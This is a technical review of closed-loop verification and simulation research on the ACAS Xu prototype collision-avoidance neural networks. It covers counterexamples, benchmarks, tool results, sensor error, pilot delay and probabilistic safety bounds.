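Without any avoidance, aircraft starting at this distance would pass less than 500 ft apart only if their relative motion pointed to within about half a degree of the ownship. With random angles, this would happen in about 0.26% of encounters, or 3,850 NMACs in a batch at equal altitude. A check once a second would detect somewhat fewer. The networks therefore reduced NMACs by more than 99%, even though they caused some of those that remained.

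The paper reports that in the unsafe cases at equal altitude, the ownship's average speed was 133 ft/s and the intruder's was 998 ft/s. This contradicts its statement that a slow intruder and a fast ownship dominate these cases.

Another of the figures must be wrong. Bak and Tran give a minimum of 927.6 ft/s for the intruder's speed and a standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s. Speeds that lie between that minimum and the 1,200 ft/s limit and average 998 ft/s cannot have a standard deviation above about 119 ft/s.

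The backward search found collisions at speeds where the simulations found none:

| Unsafe encounters | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship, equal altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder, equal altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, vertical approach | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

This doesn't mean that collisions are extremely unlikely when two aircraft fly at these speeds. Only about 45,000 of the 150 million encounters at equal altitude would have had both speeds within 10 ft/s of those in the slow-intruder encounter, and about 120 of these would have been on course for an NMAC. Even a failure that affected one in a hundred such encounters could easily have escaped notice.

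The simulations also do not estimate the risk in real airspace, because they weight every combination of speeds and headings equally, whereas real traffic is concentrated in a small part of that range.

### How much the speeds and the model matter

A single valid counterexample refutes the claim that the networks are safe throughout their operating range. The developers' earlier simulations had produced NMACs in roughly one in 10,000 encounters, but those simulations included sensor noise, which might have caused them. Bak and Tran's traces contain no noise, which rules out that explanation.

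The practical importance of the counterexamples is harder to judge. In three of the four, the intruder flies at 1,100 ft/s or more, which is close to or above the speed of sound. In two of these, the ownship is as slow as a light aircraft. Such encounters must be rare, but the networks accept these speeds as inputs and should handle them.

In the slow-intruder encounter, by contrast, the intruder flies at about 231 knots, under the US speed limit of 250 knots below 10,000 ft, and the ownship flies at about 66 knots. A turboprop and a small drone could fly at these speeds on any day. This encounter is probably the most worrying of the four for an operator, and Bak and Tran explain it more specifically than the others.

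Bak and Tran's model ignores noise and delay, which favours the ownship, but it also omits functions that might help the ownship, such as vertical manoeuvres and the averaging of scores.

Julian and colleagues describe two corrections that the developers applied outside the networks. One adds a penalty to the clear-of-conflict advisory if the ownship has been turning and the aircraft would still pass less than 4,000 ft apart. The penalty would not have changed the four encounters, because the networks never return to clear of conflict after the first turn.

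The second correction discourages the system from weakening a strong turn. In the crossing encounter, the networks weaken their first strong right after one second, so the correction might have changed the advisory. But it would not have prevented the NMAC, because the intruder would have passed about 160 ft away even if the ownship had kept turning at the strong right rate from then on.

Neither correction is therefore likely to make the prototype safe in these cases. The certified system has a different design, but the preprint's title did not distinguish between the two. Bak and Tran added the words "Early Prototype" to the title for the 2022 NASA Formal Methods symposium, which limits the claim to the networks they had tested.

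### The table or the compression

The title still attributes the danger to the compression into neural networks, but the four traces do not establish that, because the networks may have reproduced a bad decision already in the table. Checking this would require rerunning the same encounters with the table in place of the networks. No such test appears to have been published, and outsiders can't easily run one because the developers did not release the prototype's table.

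Some evidence suggests that the table also has failures. In the final comparison by Julian and colleagues, the table led to slightly more NMACs than the networks, 1.472 against 1.451 per 10,000 noisy encounters. They also show two encounters in which the networks avoid an NMAC and the table does not. In one, the networks alert seven seconds earlier, and in the other they advise a turn in the opposite direction. They attribute such improvements to the networks' smooth interpolation between grid points, where the table used the nearest entry.

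The table would plausibly fail in some of Bak and Tran's encounters too, but these results don't show which. The slow-intruder encounter is the one most likely to result from compressing the table into networks, if the jump in the angle is the cause. A table should have the same scores at −180 and 180 degrees, because they describe the same state, but a network has to learn this from examples. A long, weak turn towards the intruder's path, as in the tail chase, could come from either the table or the compression.

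The table's behaviour between grid points also depends on how the software interpolates. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, a software tutorial, warns that a poor interpolation scheme can cause collisions, but gives no example. A test of the table would have to specify the scheme, because two schemes might give different results.

The question matters for hybrid controllers like the one Clavière proposed. Pagetti (2023), one of Clavière's co-authors, presented a design in which a safety net takes over where the networks do not reproduce the table well. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* likewise looks for a hybrid solution that compresses the table and preserves the system's safety. But if the right turn in the tail chase comes from the table, the networks are reproducing the table correctly and the safety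 net would not take over.

### Later work on the same loop

No one appears to have published a reply disputing the four traces. Bak and Tran released their code, videos of the encounters and the starting states to up to 16 digits, so others can repeat the simulations. In 2024, Bak still used two of the unsafe trajectories to introduce the problem.

Later work has mostly produced new tools for studying the closed loop and has not re-examined these encounters. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) published simulation code with two flight models, a Dubins aircraft and a simulated F-16, and ran further random simulations. The MathWorks tutorial connects all 45 networks to a flight simulation and tests them in chosen scenarios.

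In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combined nnenum with Verse, a library for analysing several interacting vehicles. At each step, nnenum finds the possible advisories and Verse computes where the aircraft can go next. They report that the approach was robust in their simulations.

That statement concerns the verification method and does not contradict the counterexamples. Their printed formula for the direction to the intruder is also wrong. It gives half the true angle from the x axis, so for an ownship flying along that axis, an intruder 60 degrees to the left would appear at 30 degrees. If the software uses the same formula, the networks received wrong inputs, and the results are weak evidence about the loop that Bak and Tran tested.

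## 2023 to 2026: The ARCH benchmark and what tools can do with it

ARCH (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) is a yearly workshop for people who build verification tools. In its "friendly competition", teams run their tools on shared problems and publish the results together without a ranking. One category covers systems with neural network controllers. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak's *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* proposed a benchmark for such systems with two aircraft and the prototype networks.

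The category had not adopted the proposal by 2026, and no one appears to have published an attempt to verify it. The competition uses a much smaller vertical problem instead, and two of its tools now solve all eight cases, each in under half a second.

The prototype networks were already a standard problem in a separate competition for open-loop properties. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, which covered four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. The original checks had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished. There was no comparable set of shared problems for closed-loop analysis.

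### Eight tests

Sheikhi and Bak defined eight tests, T1 to T8. In each test, the ownship starts at the origin and flies straight, and the intruder starts at least 60,760 ft away, where the networks are not yet active. The tests differ in which quantities they vary over their full range and which they fix. T8 varies all of them: the intruder's position within a ring 2,400 ft wide, its heading and both aircraft's speeds.

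Sheikhi and Bak estimated how close each test is to the boundary of safety by running two million random simulations of it, half with the aircraft at the same altitude and half with a vertical approach. The intruder flew straight, and both aircraft followed the Dubins model.

| Test | What varies | Fixed speeds, ownship and intruder | NMACs, same altitude | NMACs, vertical approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
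| T1 | Position | 111 and 1,019 ft/s | 2,333 | 0 |
| T2 | Both speeds | – | 5,963 | 0 |
| T3 | Heading | 109 and 695 ft/s | 2,258 | 0 |
| T4 | Position, heading | 133 and 1,194 ft/s | 687 | 3 |
| T5 | Position, intruder's speed | 113 ft/s (ownship only) | 258 | 5 |
| T6 | Both speeds, heading | – | 22 | 0 |
| T7 | Position, both speeds | – | 4 | 0 |
| T8 | Position, both speeds, heading | – | 8 | 0 |

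The smaller tests have more collisions because of their fixed values. T1, T3, T4 and T5 all use an ownship slower than 135 ft/s, and most of the collisions that Bak and Tran found in random simulation involved aircraft that slow. For T2, T3 and T6, the published table gives the intruder's starting distance but not its direction, so anyone repeating those tests needs the accompanying code.

The proposal includes a second flight model, a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables. This aircraft has to bank before it turns, and its own low-level controllers move the control surfaces. Sheikhi and Bak reported collision rates only for the Dubins model.

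### Per cent or per million

The counts above treat the published rates as percentages. The column headings give the rates in per cent, but the captions describe them as collisions per million simulations. They must be percentages, because the rate for T1 is 0.2333 and a million runs cannot produce a fraction of a collision. As a percentage, 0.2333 is exactly 2,333 collisions in a million runs. The four decimal places also match the precision of a million runs, since one run is 0.0001% of the total.

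One entry fits neither reading and is presumably a misprint. For T7 with an intruder in a strong right turn, the table gives 0.00009, which would be 0.9 of a run even as a percentage.

Bak and Tran's 2022 simulations provide another check. They averaged 17.07 NMACs in 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, or 11.4 per million. T8 covers almost the same encounters and produced eight NMACs, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the rate were per million, T8's NMAC rate would be about 14,000 times lower than that of the 2022 simulations.

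This agreement also eases a doubt about the software. The proposal gives the direction to the intruder, before subtracting the ownship's heading, as

arctan[Δy/(Δx + ρ)]

where Δx and Δy are the intruder's position minus the ownship's. The correct expression is twice this, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues printed the same mistake. Code with this mistake would probably produce a very different collision rate, so the mistake is more likely to be in the text than in the code.

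### Intruders that turn

Sheikhi and Bak suggested letting the intruder either hold one turn rate for the whole encounter or choose any of the five commands every second. They simulated only the first option, with the aircraft at the same altitude. The table gives the number of NMACs in a million runs.

| Intruder's command | T1 | T6 | T8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2,333 | 22 | 8 |
| Weak left | 10,607 | 1,067 | 583 |
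| Weak right | 0 | 1,064 | 599 |
| Strong left | 3,685 | 1,680 | 411 |
| Strong right | 5,135 | 1,333 | 450 |

In T8, a constant turn makes an NMAC 50 to 75 times as frequent. One likely reason is that an intruder in a strong turn circles back every two minutes, while one that flies straight passes the ownship only once. The turning intruder's path also keeps bending after the ownship has chosen which way to turn. Sheikhi and Bak did not run the same encounters without avoidance, so their figures can't show how many of these NMACs a better controller would have prevented.

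In T1, the number of NMACs depended heavily on the geometry of the encounter. With the speeds and the starting heading fixed, a weak left turn by the intruder caused more than 10,000 NMACs and a weak right turn caused none.

If the intruder can choose a new turn every second, the outcome depends mainly on speed. Sheikhi and Bak consider the system clearly unsafe against a faster intruder that always turns towards the ownship. They leave open whether the networks can keep the ownship safe from a slower one. They also suggest letting aircraft change speed by up to 5 ft/s each second, and adding noise and delay.

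### Rare collisions as a test

A search tool that tries 1,000 random encounters has a 99.7% chance of finding an NMAC in T2 but only a 0.8% chance in T8. To do better, it has to use near misses to guide its search. A few hundred random simulations will often be enough to falsify T1, T2 and T3. T6, T7 and T8 are difficult to falsify this way, but Sheikhi and Bak describe all eight tests as difficult.

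Nearly all the encounters are safe, but proof tools have difficulty showing this for those next to a collision. The safety margin there is so small that even a slightly loose over-approximation touches the NMAC zone. The known collisions also help expose faulty tools, because a tool that declares a whole test safe must be wrong.

But this also means that no tool can prove any of the eight tests safe at equal altitude. It can refute them, or prove that some of the starting states are safe. T4 and T5 also produced collisions with a vertical approach. T8 includes their starting states, so it is unsafe too if all the tests use the same range of tau. That leaves T1, T2, T3, T6 and T7 with a vertical approach as candidates for a complete proof. Zero collisions in a million runs is weak evidence that they are safe, since the true rate could still be as high as three in a million.

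Sheikhi and Bak believed that the tools of 2023 could not fully verify T8. A rough calculation supports them. The ring of starting positions covers 934 million square feet, about 234 times the starting area of one of the ten scenarios, which nnenum proved safe in 172 seconds on average. At that rate, covering the ring for one heading and one pair of speeds would take 11 hours. Headings in steps of one degree and speeds in steps of 10 ft/s give 4.75 million combinations, which would take about 6,000 years on the same computer. The aircraft fly apart in many of these combinations, which would reduce the work, and a large server would be faster. But each piece would be harder to verify than the ten scenarios, where the speeds and headings were exact.

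Large starting sets cause trouble even in much simpler systems. Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, tested four tools from the ARCH competition on a pendulum with only two state variables. All four handled a small starting set. With a set five times as large, the over-approximation grew out of control in three tools, and the fourth stopped after seven of the 20 steps. NNV could handle the larger set only after it was split into many pieces, 160 in their example.

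Refuting T8 is far easier than mapping its safe part. Bak and Tran's backward search over the full range of speeds usually found a collision in under a minute.

### The benchmark that the competition kept

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 benchmarks, including a cruise control system, a quadrotor and several pendulums, but not the ACAS Xu proposal. The same 12 appeared in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which carried them over from 2024. The workshop's only new benchmark proposal in 2026 concerned temporal logic, according to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026).

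Sasaki and colleagues kept the old set because several problems remain open and a stable set makes years easier to compare. They also call for harder benchmarks, with larger networks and richer dynamics. The ACAS Xu prototype would at least add depth, since its networks have six hidden layers and none of the current controllers has more than five.

Collision avoidance is represented only by VCAS, a small problem based on VerticalCAS.

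| | VCAS | ACAS Xu, test T8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | Nine, for climbs and descents | Five, for turns |
| Networks | 9, with 100 hidden units each | 45, with 300 hidden units each |
| Starting states | A 4 ft range of altitude and four descent rates | A ring of positions, all headings and all speeds |
| Conversion to network inputs | None | From map coordinates to distance and angles |
| Duration | 10 seconds | Often more than a minute |

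The intruder flies level, and the ownship starts 129 to 133 ft above it. The ownship is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s, the previous advisory is COC, and tau is 25 seconds. The two altitudes must differ by more than 100 ft at each of the next ten one-second checks.

The pilot has some freedom in choosing the acceleration. Under CL1500, for example, it can be g/4, 7g/24 or g/3. The property should hold for every choice, but tools that cannot handle this may always take the middle value, or always take the "worst" one, which brings the ownship closest to the intruder.

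### Why the answers come out as they do

A short calculation reproduces the benchmark's results. Suppose that the networks command CL1500 in the first second and keep doing so. If the ownship starts s₀ above the intruder and descends at d, its height above the intruder after k seconds is

s_k = s₀ − dk + ak²/2

With s₀ = 129 ft, d = 22.5 ft/s and the worst acceleration of 8.05 ft/s², the heights after one, two and three seconds are 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 ft. The third is below 100 ft, so the case is unsafe. The table gives the lowest height and the tools' verdict for each case.

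| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | 109 ft, safe | 106 ft, safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | 103 ft, safe | 98 ft, unsafe |
| 25.5 ft/s | 95 ft, unsafe | 89 ft, unsafe |
| 28.5 ft/s | 86 ft, unsafe | 79 ft, unsafe |

All eight verdicts match the calculation. In the three safe cases, a tool mainly has to prove that the networks command the climb at once. If they issued COC for the first second and the pilot did not accelerate, the ownship would come within 95 ft of the intruder's altitude even at the slowest descent rate.

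An "unsafe" verdict here does not mean that an NMAC occurs. Tau falls from 25 to 15 seconds during the test, so at the last check the aircraft are still 15 seconds away from losing horizontal separation. Even in the worst case, an ownship that keeps climbing is more than 200 ft above the intruder by then.

The five unsafe verdicts are therefore compatible with the closed-loop proofs for VerticalCAS. The benchmark's hidden layers have 20 units, and its accelerations are between g/4 and g/3, or up to g/8 for COC. The layer size and accelerations both match those of the first VerticalCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe in 2019, so the networks may be the same.

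### Results of the tools

The table gives the latest time in seconds for each case. The results for CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach are from 2026. NNV last took part in 2025.

| Case | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, 19.5 ft/s | 0.215 | 0.281 | 0.022 | 5.445 |
| Middle, 22.5 ft/s | 0.129 | 0.386 | 0.001 | 3.619 |
| Middle, 25.5 ft/s | 0.065 | 0.030 | under 0.001 | 3.592 |
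| Middle, 28.5 ft/s | 0.064 | 0.034 | under 0.001 | 3.603 |
| Worst, 19.5 ft/s | 0.118 | 0.269 | – | 3.618 |
| Worst, 22.5 ft/s | 0.061 | 0.204 | – | 3.502 |
| Worst, 25.5 ft/s | 0.042 | 0.030 | – | 3.462 |
| Worst, 28.5 ft/s | 0.032 | 0.040 | – | 3.387 |

The tools' results agree on every case they cover. The fourth tool in 2026, immrax, has no result for VCAS because it supports only controllers that respond continuously, and VCAS issues one advisory a second.

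Siefert and colleagues report that in 2022 and 2023 only NNV used reachability analysis on VCAS, while CORA and JuliaReach looked for violations by simulation. In 2026, however, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved all three safe cases, and JuliaReach proved the two with the middle acceleration.

Little of this would carry over to ACAS Xu. CORA and JuliaReach rely on programs written specially for VCAS, because their general software does not support a controller that switches between several networks. CROWN-Reach proves at each step that the whole set of states receives the same advisory. That works for a 4 ft range of altitude, but a larger set of encounters would soon receive more than one advisory.

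The times also look less impressive beside those for other benchmarks. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes for the quadrotor, after cutting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved the same property only after narrowing the starting range of each position and velocity to a hundredth of its width.

The counterexamples and unlimited-time proofs of Teuber and colleagues concern larger VerticalCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 units, so these results should not be mixed with the VCAS results either.

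### Keeping every choice of the pilot

With three possible accelerations each second, a pilot can fly up to 59,049 different sequences in ten seconds. The "worst" rule does not cover them all, because a stronger climb leads to different states, where the networks might issue a different advisory. A weaker climb always leaves the ownship lower if the advisories stay the same.

Akintunde and colleagues developed an approach that can keep all the choices. As Julian and Kochenderfer describe it, they used mixed-integer linear programming to prove closed-loop properties of neural network agents. Such a program combines linear constraints with variables that can only be zero or one. For a ReLU with input x between a negative value l and a positive value u, the output y satisfies

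y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

where δ is zero or one. If δ is one, the constraints force y to equal x, and if δ is zero, they force y to be zero. The encoding is therefore exact, unlike the triangle used with star sets. More zero-or-one variables can represent the pilot's choice of acceleration.

The method suits VCAS because the vertical motion is linear. But each network run has 100 ReLUs, so ten seconds need up to 1,000 of these variables, before counting those for the pilot's choices. This helps explain why VENMAS, the group's tool and a participant in an earlier ARCH competition, slows down sharply over longer periods.

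Siefert and colleagues kept all the choices by using hybrid zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a single convex shape, but a hybrid one also contains zero-or-one variables, so it can represent many separate pieces at once. Their analysis took three steps:

1. They represented each network's inputs and outputs as one set. This is exact because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces.
2. They worked out which advisories can follow COC while the ownship is 100 to 400 ft above the intruder. Only COC and CL1500 can come next, and later also SCL1500 and SCL2500. The list then stopped growing, so they could leave out the other five networks.
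3. They combined the networks, the motion and the pilot's choices into a single set of all possible pairs of a state and its successor. Intersecting this set with the current states gives the states one second later.

The combined set had 842 binary variables and took 2.8 seconds to build. The search then found a violation in 0.8 seconds. This result applies to the benchmark as a whole, so it does not show whether the slowest descent is safe for every choice of acceleration.

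Their model also repeats a units error from the competition reports, which give the target climb rates in feet per second instead of feet per minute. CL1500 therefore appears to call for a climb at 1,500 ft/s instead of 25 ft/s, and the pilot in the model keeps accelerating without ever reaching that rate. The error does not affect the verdict, because the violations occur in the first few seconds, before the ownship is climbing at 25 ft/s.

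### Matching the table exactly

Other recent work on the stand-in systems avoids closed-loop analysis. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combined networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS with small lookup tables of the networks' mistakes. They ran each network on every grid point of the original table and stored each point where it gave the wrong advisory. In use, the system checks the stored exceptions first and runs the network only if it finds no match.

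The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units. The networks were right for at least 97% of the data, and the combined system matched the table at every grid point. It was almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the original for HorizontalCAS and more than one order of magnitude smaller for VerticalCAS. Christensen and colleagues released their code, which researchers who studied the idea earlier had not done.

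This guarantee covers only the grid points. An earlier safety-net study checked whole boxes of states, but only for one pair of speeds and a tau of zero. Neither check proves that the aircraft stay apart, because both only compare the system's advisories with the table's.

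## Sensor error, slow responses and inexact turns

Most closed-loop proofs for these networks assume that the ownship measures the encounter exactly and moves exactly as commanded. Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed parts of this assumption in 2019. With a position error of 5%, they could no longer prove the turn networks safe. With a three-second pilot delay, aircraft using the vertical networks could reach an NMAC until they blocked repeated reversals in the analysis. Later studies have put an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC, or extended proofs for vertical manoeuvres to allow for small recurring errors.

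### What the full design does with a measurement

An aircraft can work out an intruder's distance from the time its transponder takes to reply, and its direction from differences in the strength and phase of the signal. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, the direction is hard to estimate, and the errors tend to persist from one measurement to the next.

ACAS Xu tracks the intruder with an unscented Kalman filter, which predicts the intruder's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter produces a set of possible states, each weighted by its likelihood. The system averages each advisory's score over this set and selects the one with the best average.

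As in the prototype networks, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Using the average can lead to a different choice than using the most likely state, for example when the intruder is almost straight ahead and the filter produces two possible states.

| Possible state | Weight | Score for strong left | Score for strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly to the left | 0.6 | 30 | 10 |
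| Intruder slightly to the right | 0.4 | 10 | 80 |
| Weighted average | | 22 | 38 |

Strong right is better in the more likely state but a bad mistake in the other, so the system chooses strong left. This is why Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained their networks to reproduce the table's scores and not only its best advisory.

The verified loops leave out the filter and the average, and run one network on one exact state. Including the filter and the average would make a proof much harder. The analysis would have to track the filter's estimate as well as the aircraft, because the estimate depends on earlier measurements. It would also have to analyse several network runs at once, because the advisory depends on their combined scores.

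### An error at the start and an error every second

Many of the forward analyses begin with a range of starting positions because the analyst doesn't know where the encounter starts, but the controller still receives the true state in every cycle. Sensor error is different because it gives the controller a wrong state, and the error can change from cycle to cycle.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) describes recurring error for a general linear system. In simplified form, the state x and the measurement y at step t are

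x[t+1] = A x[t] + B u[t] + B_w w[t]

y[t] = C x[t] + D_w w[t]

where u is the network's command and w is an outside disturbance that may take a new value at every step. The matrix D_w determines how strongly the disturbance affects what the network receives.

A simple controller shows why this is harder to analyse. An intruder approaches head-on, and in every cycle the ownship moves 40 ft sideways, away from the side where the intruder appears to be. If the intruder is actually 10 ft to the left and the measurements are exact, the ownship moves right every time, and after 13 cycles the intruder is 530 ft to the left. The result is similar for any other starting position within 50 ft of the centre line, because the ownship never changes direction.

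If each measurement can be wrong by up to 50 ft, the ownship can alternate between moving left and right until the aircraft collide. For example, the intruder may appear 40 ft to the right, so the ownship moves left, which leaves the intruder 30 ft to its right. The next reading may put the intruder 20 ft to the left, so the ownship moves back to where it was.

A constant error would be harmless here, because the ownship would still keep moving in one direction. Errors are dangerous when they change at the wrong moments, and a proof for bounded error must cover every such sequence, however unlikely. If each error were drawn uniformly at random from −50 to 50 ft, this alternation would last 12 cycles about once in 3.8 million encounters.

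### Position error in the turn networks

Julian and Kochenderfer added position error to the HorizontalCAS analysis by changing how the cell method lists the possible advisories. For each cell, they extended the ranges of x and y outward by 5% of the distance to the cell's centre and used ReluVal to find every advisory the network could issue in the larger box. The cell itself kept its size, because the error affects the network's inputs, not the aircraft's actual positions.

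For an intruder 40,000 ft away, the box grows by 2,000 ft in each direction. At 2,000 ft it grows by only 100 ft, but this turns a cell 100 ft wide into a box 300 ft wide, with nine times the area. If the intruder is straight ahead, a sideways error of 5% changes its apparent direction by 2.9 degrees. Heading, speeds and tau remained exact.

ReluVal took about 100 times as long with the larger boxes, which implies more than 20,000 CPU-hours.

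The analysis could not prove the system safe. In many cells, strong left and strong right advisories were both possible after every previous advisory, so the ownship could keep reversing its turn until an NMAC occurred. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest a heavier penalty for reversals, or a rule against repeated ones, but report no safety proof with either change.

The larger boxes add to the cell method's excess, so this result doesn't establish that a 5% error would cause a collision. The test is also harsher than the full design in one respect, because the error enters a single network run with no filter or averaging to reduce it.

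### A pilot who responds late

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer studied a pilot who may take up to three seconds to respond. In each second, the pilot may follow any of the last three advisories. The analysis therefore must record, for each reachable cell, which sequences of three advisories could have led there. Nine advisories give 729 such sequences, compared with nine possibilities when only the previous advisory matters.

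Even with the narrowest acceleration limits from the main study, many NMACs were still reachable. The cause was again repeated reversal. If the intruder is just above the ownship, the system commands a descent. A pilot who is still following an earlier climb advisory climbs past the intruder. The system then commands a climb, just as the pilot begins the descent.

A short calculation shows how this can continue. Suppose the intruder flies level, the system always directs the ownship away from it, and the pilot always responds three seconds late. The ownship can then alternate between accelerating upward for three seconds and downward for three seconds. At 12.2 ft/s², its vertical speed swings between 18.3 ft/s down and 18.3 ft/s up, and it never gets more than 14 ft from the intruder's altitude. It stays well inside the 100 ft limit even though every advisory is sensible when the system issues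 it.

Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed only one reversal. They counted reversals along each path and continued the previous advisory wherever the network would have reversed a second time. With this rule, no NMAC was reachable when tau reached zero, which is the moment their published plot shows. They do not give a minimum separation.

The rule does little harm in this test because the intruder flies level. Avoiding an intruder that changed from a climb to a descent and back might require a second reversal, which the rule would forbid.

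Three seconds is also a fairly short delay for a human pilot. TCAS uses a five-second delay when it projects the effect of an advisory. The ACAS X tables use a geometric distribution, which gives a pilot who hasn't yet responded the same chance of responding in each second. If the average delay were five seconds, about half of the responses would take longer than three. This distribution has no maximum delay, so a reachability proof has to assume that the slowest responses don't occur.

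### Noise, turn rates and delay in the benchmark

The proposal for eight ACAS Xu tests, *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, also suggests three variants with imperfect sensors or controls:

| Variant | Suggested range |
|---|---|
| Position noise | 100 ft for each aircraft |
| Weak turns | 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second |
| Strong turns | 2.8 to 3.2 degrees per second |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 0.25 seconds |

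Sheikhi and Bak's own experiments include none of these variants, and the ARCH competition has not adopted the benchmark.

If the two position errors point in opposite directions, the intruder's relative position is wrong by 200 ft. That is 5% of the distance at 4,000 ft but only 0.5% at 40,000 ft, so beyond 4,000 ft this variant is milder than Julian and Kochenderfer's test.

Bak and Tran's rounding also gives the network a slightly wrong position, but the error is always the same for a given state. Their backward search could allow for noise by testing neighbouring squares too. With squares 250 ft wide and a relative error of up to 200 ft along each axis, a true position in one square could produce a reading in that square or any of the eight around it. The search would have to keep the square if a reading in any of those nine gave the required advisory, so it would discard fewer squares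 and follow more branches.

The turn-rate band is ±0.2 degrees per second, the same error that Julian and Kochenderfer's retrained HorizontalCAS networks could tolerate. Its effect on position grows with time. After 30 seconds of a strong left turn at 600 ft/s, an ownship turning at 2.8 degrees per second is about 1,760 ft from where it would be at 3.2 degrees per second.

If the turn rate could take a range of values, the backward search could also no longer use its exact linear step. The equations would multiply an unknown turn rate by an unknown velocity, so the search would need an over-approximation.

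The suggested delay is shorter than the one-second delay in Clavière and colleagues' model, but it varies. A strong turn that begins 0.25 seconds late at 600 ft/s follows the same arc, shifted 150 ft forward. If the command changes from strong left to strong right, the same delay causes a heading error of 1.5 degrees. Because the delay varies, an analysis has to include every heading in between, whereas a fixed delay produces only one.

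### Limiting the probability of a collision

Reachability analysis treats a one-in-a-million sequence of pilot errors the same as a likely one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) keeps the cells but calculates an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC from each cell. The paper applies this method to VerticalCAS networks that also receive the intruder's climb rate.

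Each cell that contains an NMAC has a probability of one. For any other cell c, the limit is

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ × [max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)]

A(c) contains the advisories that the network can issue somewhere in the cell, and pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as a particular acceleration. Cᵢ contains every cell that the aircraft might enter with that outcome. The formula takes the worst advisory and the worst next cell, so within the model the true probability cannot be higher than the calculated one.

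Suppose the ownship is following CL1500. Leaving out the intruder's accelerations, one step might look like this:

| Ownship's acceleration | Probability | Limits in the possible next cells | Worst limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| g/3 upward | 0.5 | 0.02 and 0.04 | 0.04 |
| g/2 upward | 0.3 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 |
| g/3 downward | 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.20 |

The limit for this cell is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.063. If the network could issue more than one new advisory in the cell, the analysis would repeat the calculation for each and keep the largest result.

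The probabilities and accelerations for CL1500 are those of the actual model. The ownship responds to the previous advisory, which represents a one-cycle delay. After any advisory other than COC, it accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The intruder accelerates upward at g/8, downward at g/8 or not at all, with equal probability.

#### Where the cells have to be small

Taking the worst case in every cell can make the limit useless, so Katz, Julian and colleagues divided the cells in two stages. They began with one large cell and ran the network at its corners. If the advisories at the corners differed, they split the cell without calling ReluVal, and only in the directions where the advisory changed. Otherwise, ReluVal checked the whole cell. This method took 11 minutes for the full model, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

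In the second stage, they split a cell if the limits in its possible next cells differed by more than a chosen threshold. They tested this on encounters in which the intruder was descending at 90 ft/s and 40 seconds remained before the loss of horizontal separation.

| Threshold for splitting | Cells | Time | Upper limit on P(NMAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
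| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, with extra splits where the choice of advisory matters | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same networks and flight model. The limit fell from 100% to 2.7% only because the analysis became more precise, so a high limit alone is not evidence of a dangerous network.

#### The result for all starting states

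Analyzing the full model took about ten days on nine processor cores. From any starting state with 40 seconds left, the probability of an NMAC is below 6.05%. When both aircraft start in level flight, it is below 4.73%.

The limit is highest in an encounter where both aircraft descend rapidly. The ownship starts about 660 ft above the intruder and descends at 99 to 100 ft/s, the fastest rate in the model, while the intruder descends at about 78 ft/s. If both held these rates, the ownship would pass through the intruder's altitude after about 30 seconds.

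Katz, Julian and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from each of several starting points. In level flight, the simulated probabilities were only slightly below the calculated limits, so much of the 4.73% seems to come from the assumed pilot and intruder behaviour rather than the size of the cells. The researchers described their response model as conservative and planned to try others.

A limit of this kind can allow for occasional wrong responses, which would make an ordinary reachability proof fail. But it does not rule out a collision, and it holds only if the assumed probabilities are right. The model draws a new acceleration every second, so five wrong responses in a row have a probability of 0.03%. A pilot who has misunderstood an advisory may well keep making the same mistake, which would make five in a row far more likely.

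The calculation also stops when tau reaches zero, so unlike the 2019 proof, it doesn't cover an intruder that stays alongside. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of network inputs, which would make the method harder to apply to the prototype ACAS Xu networks.

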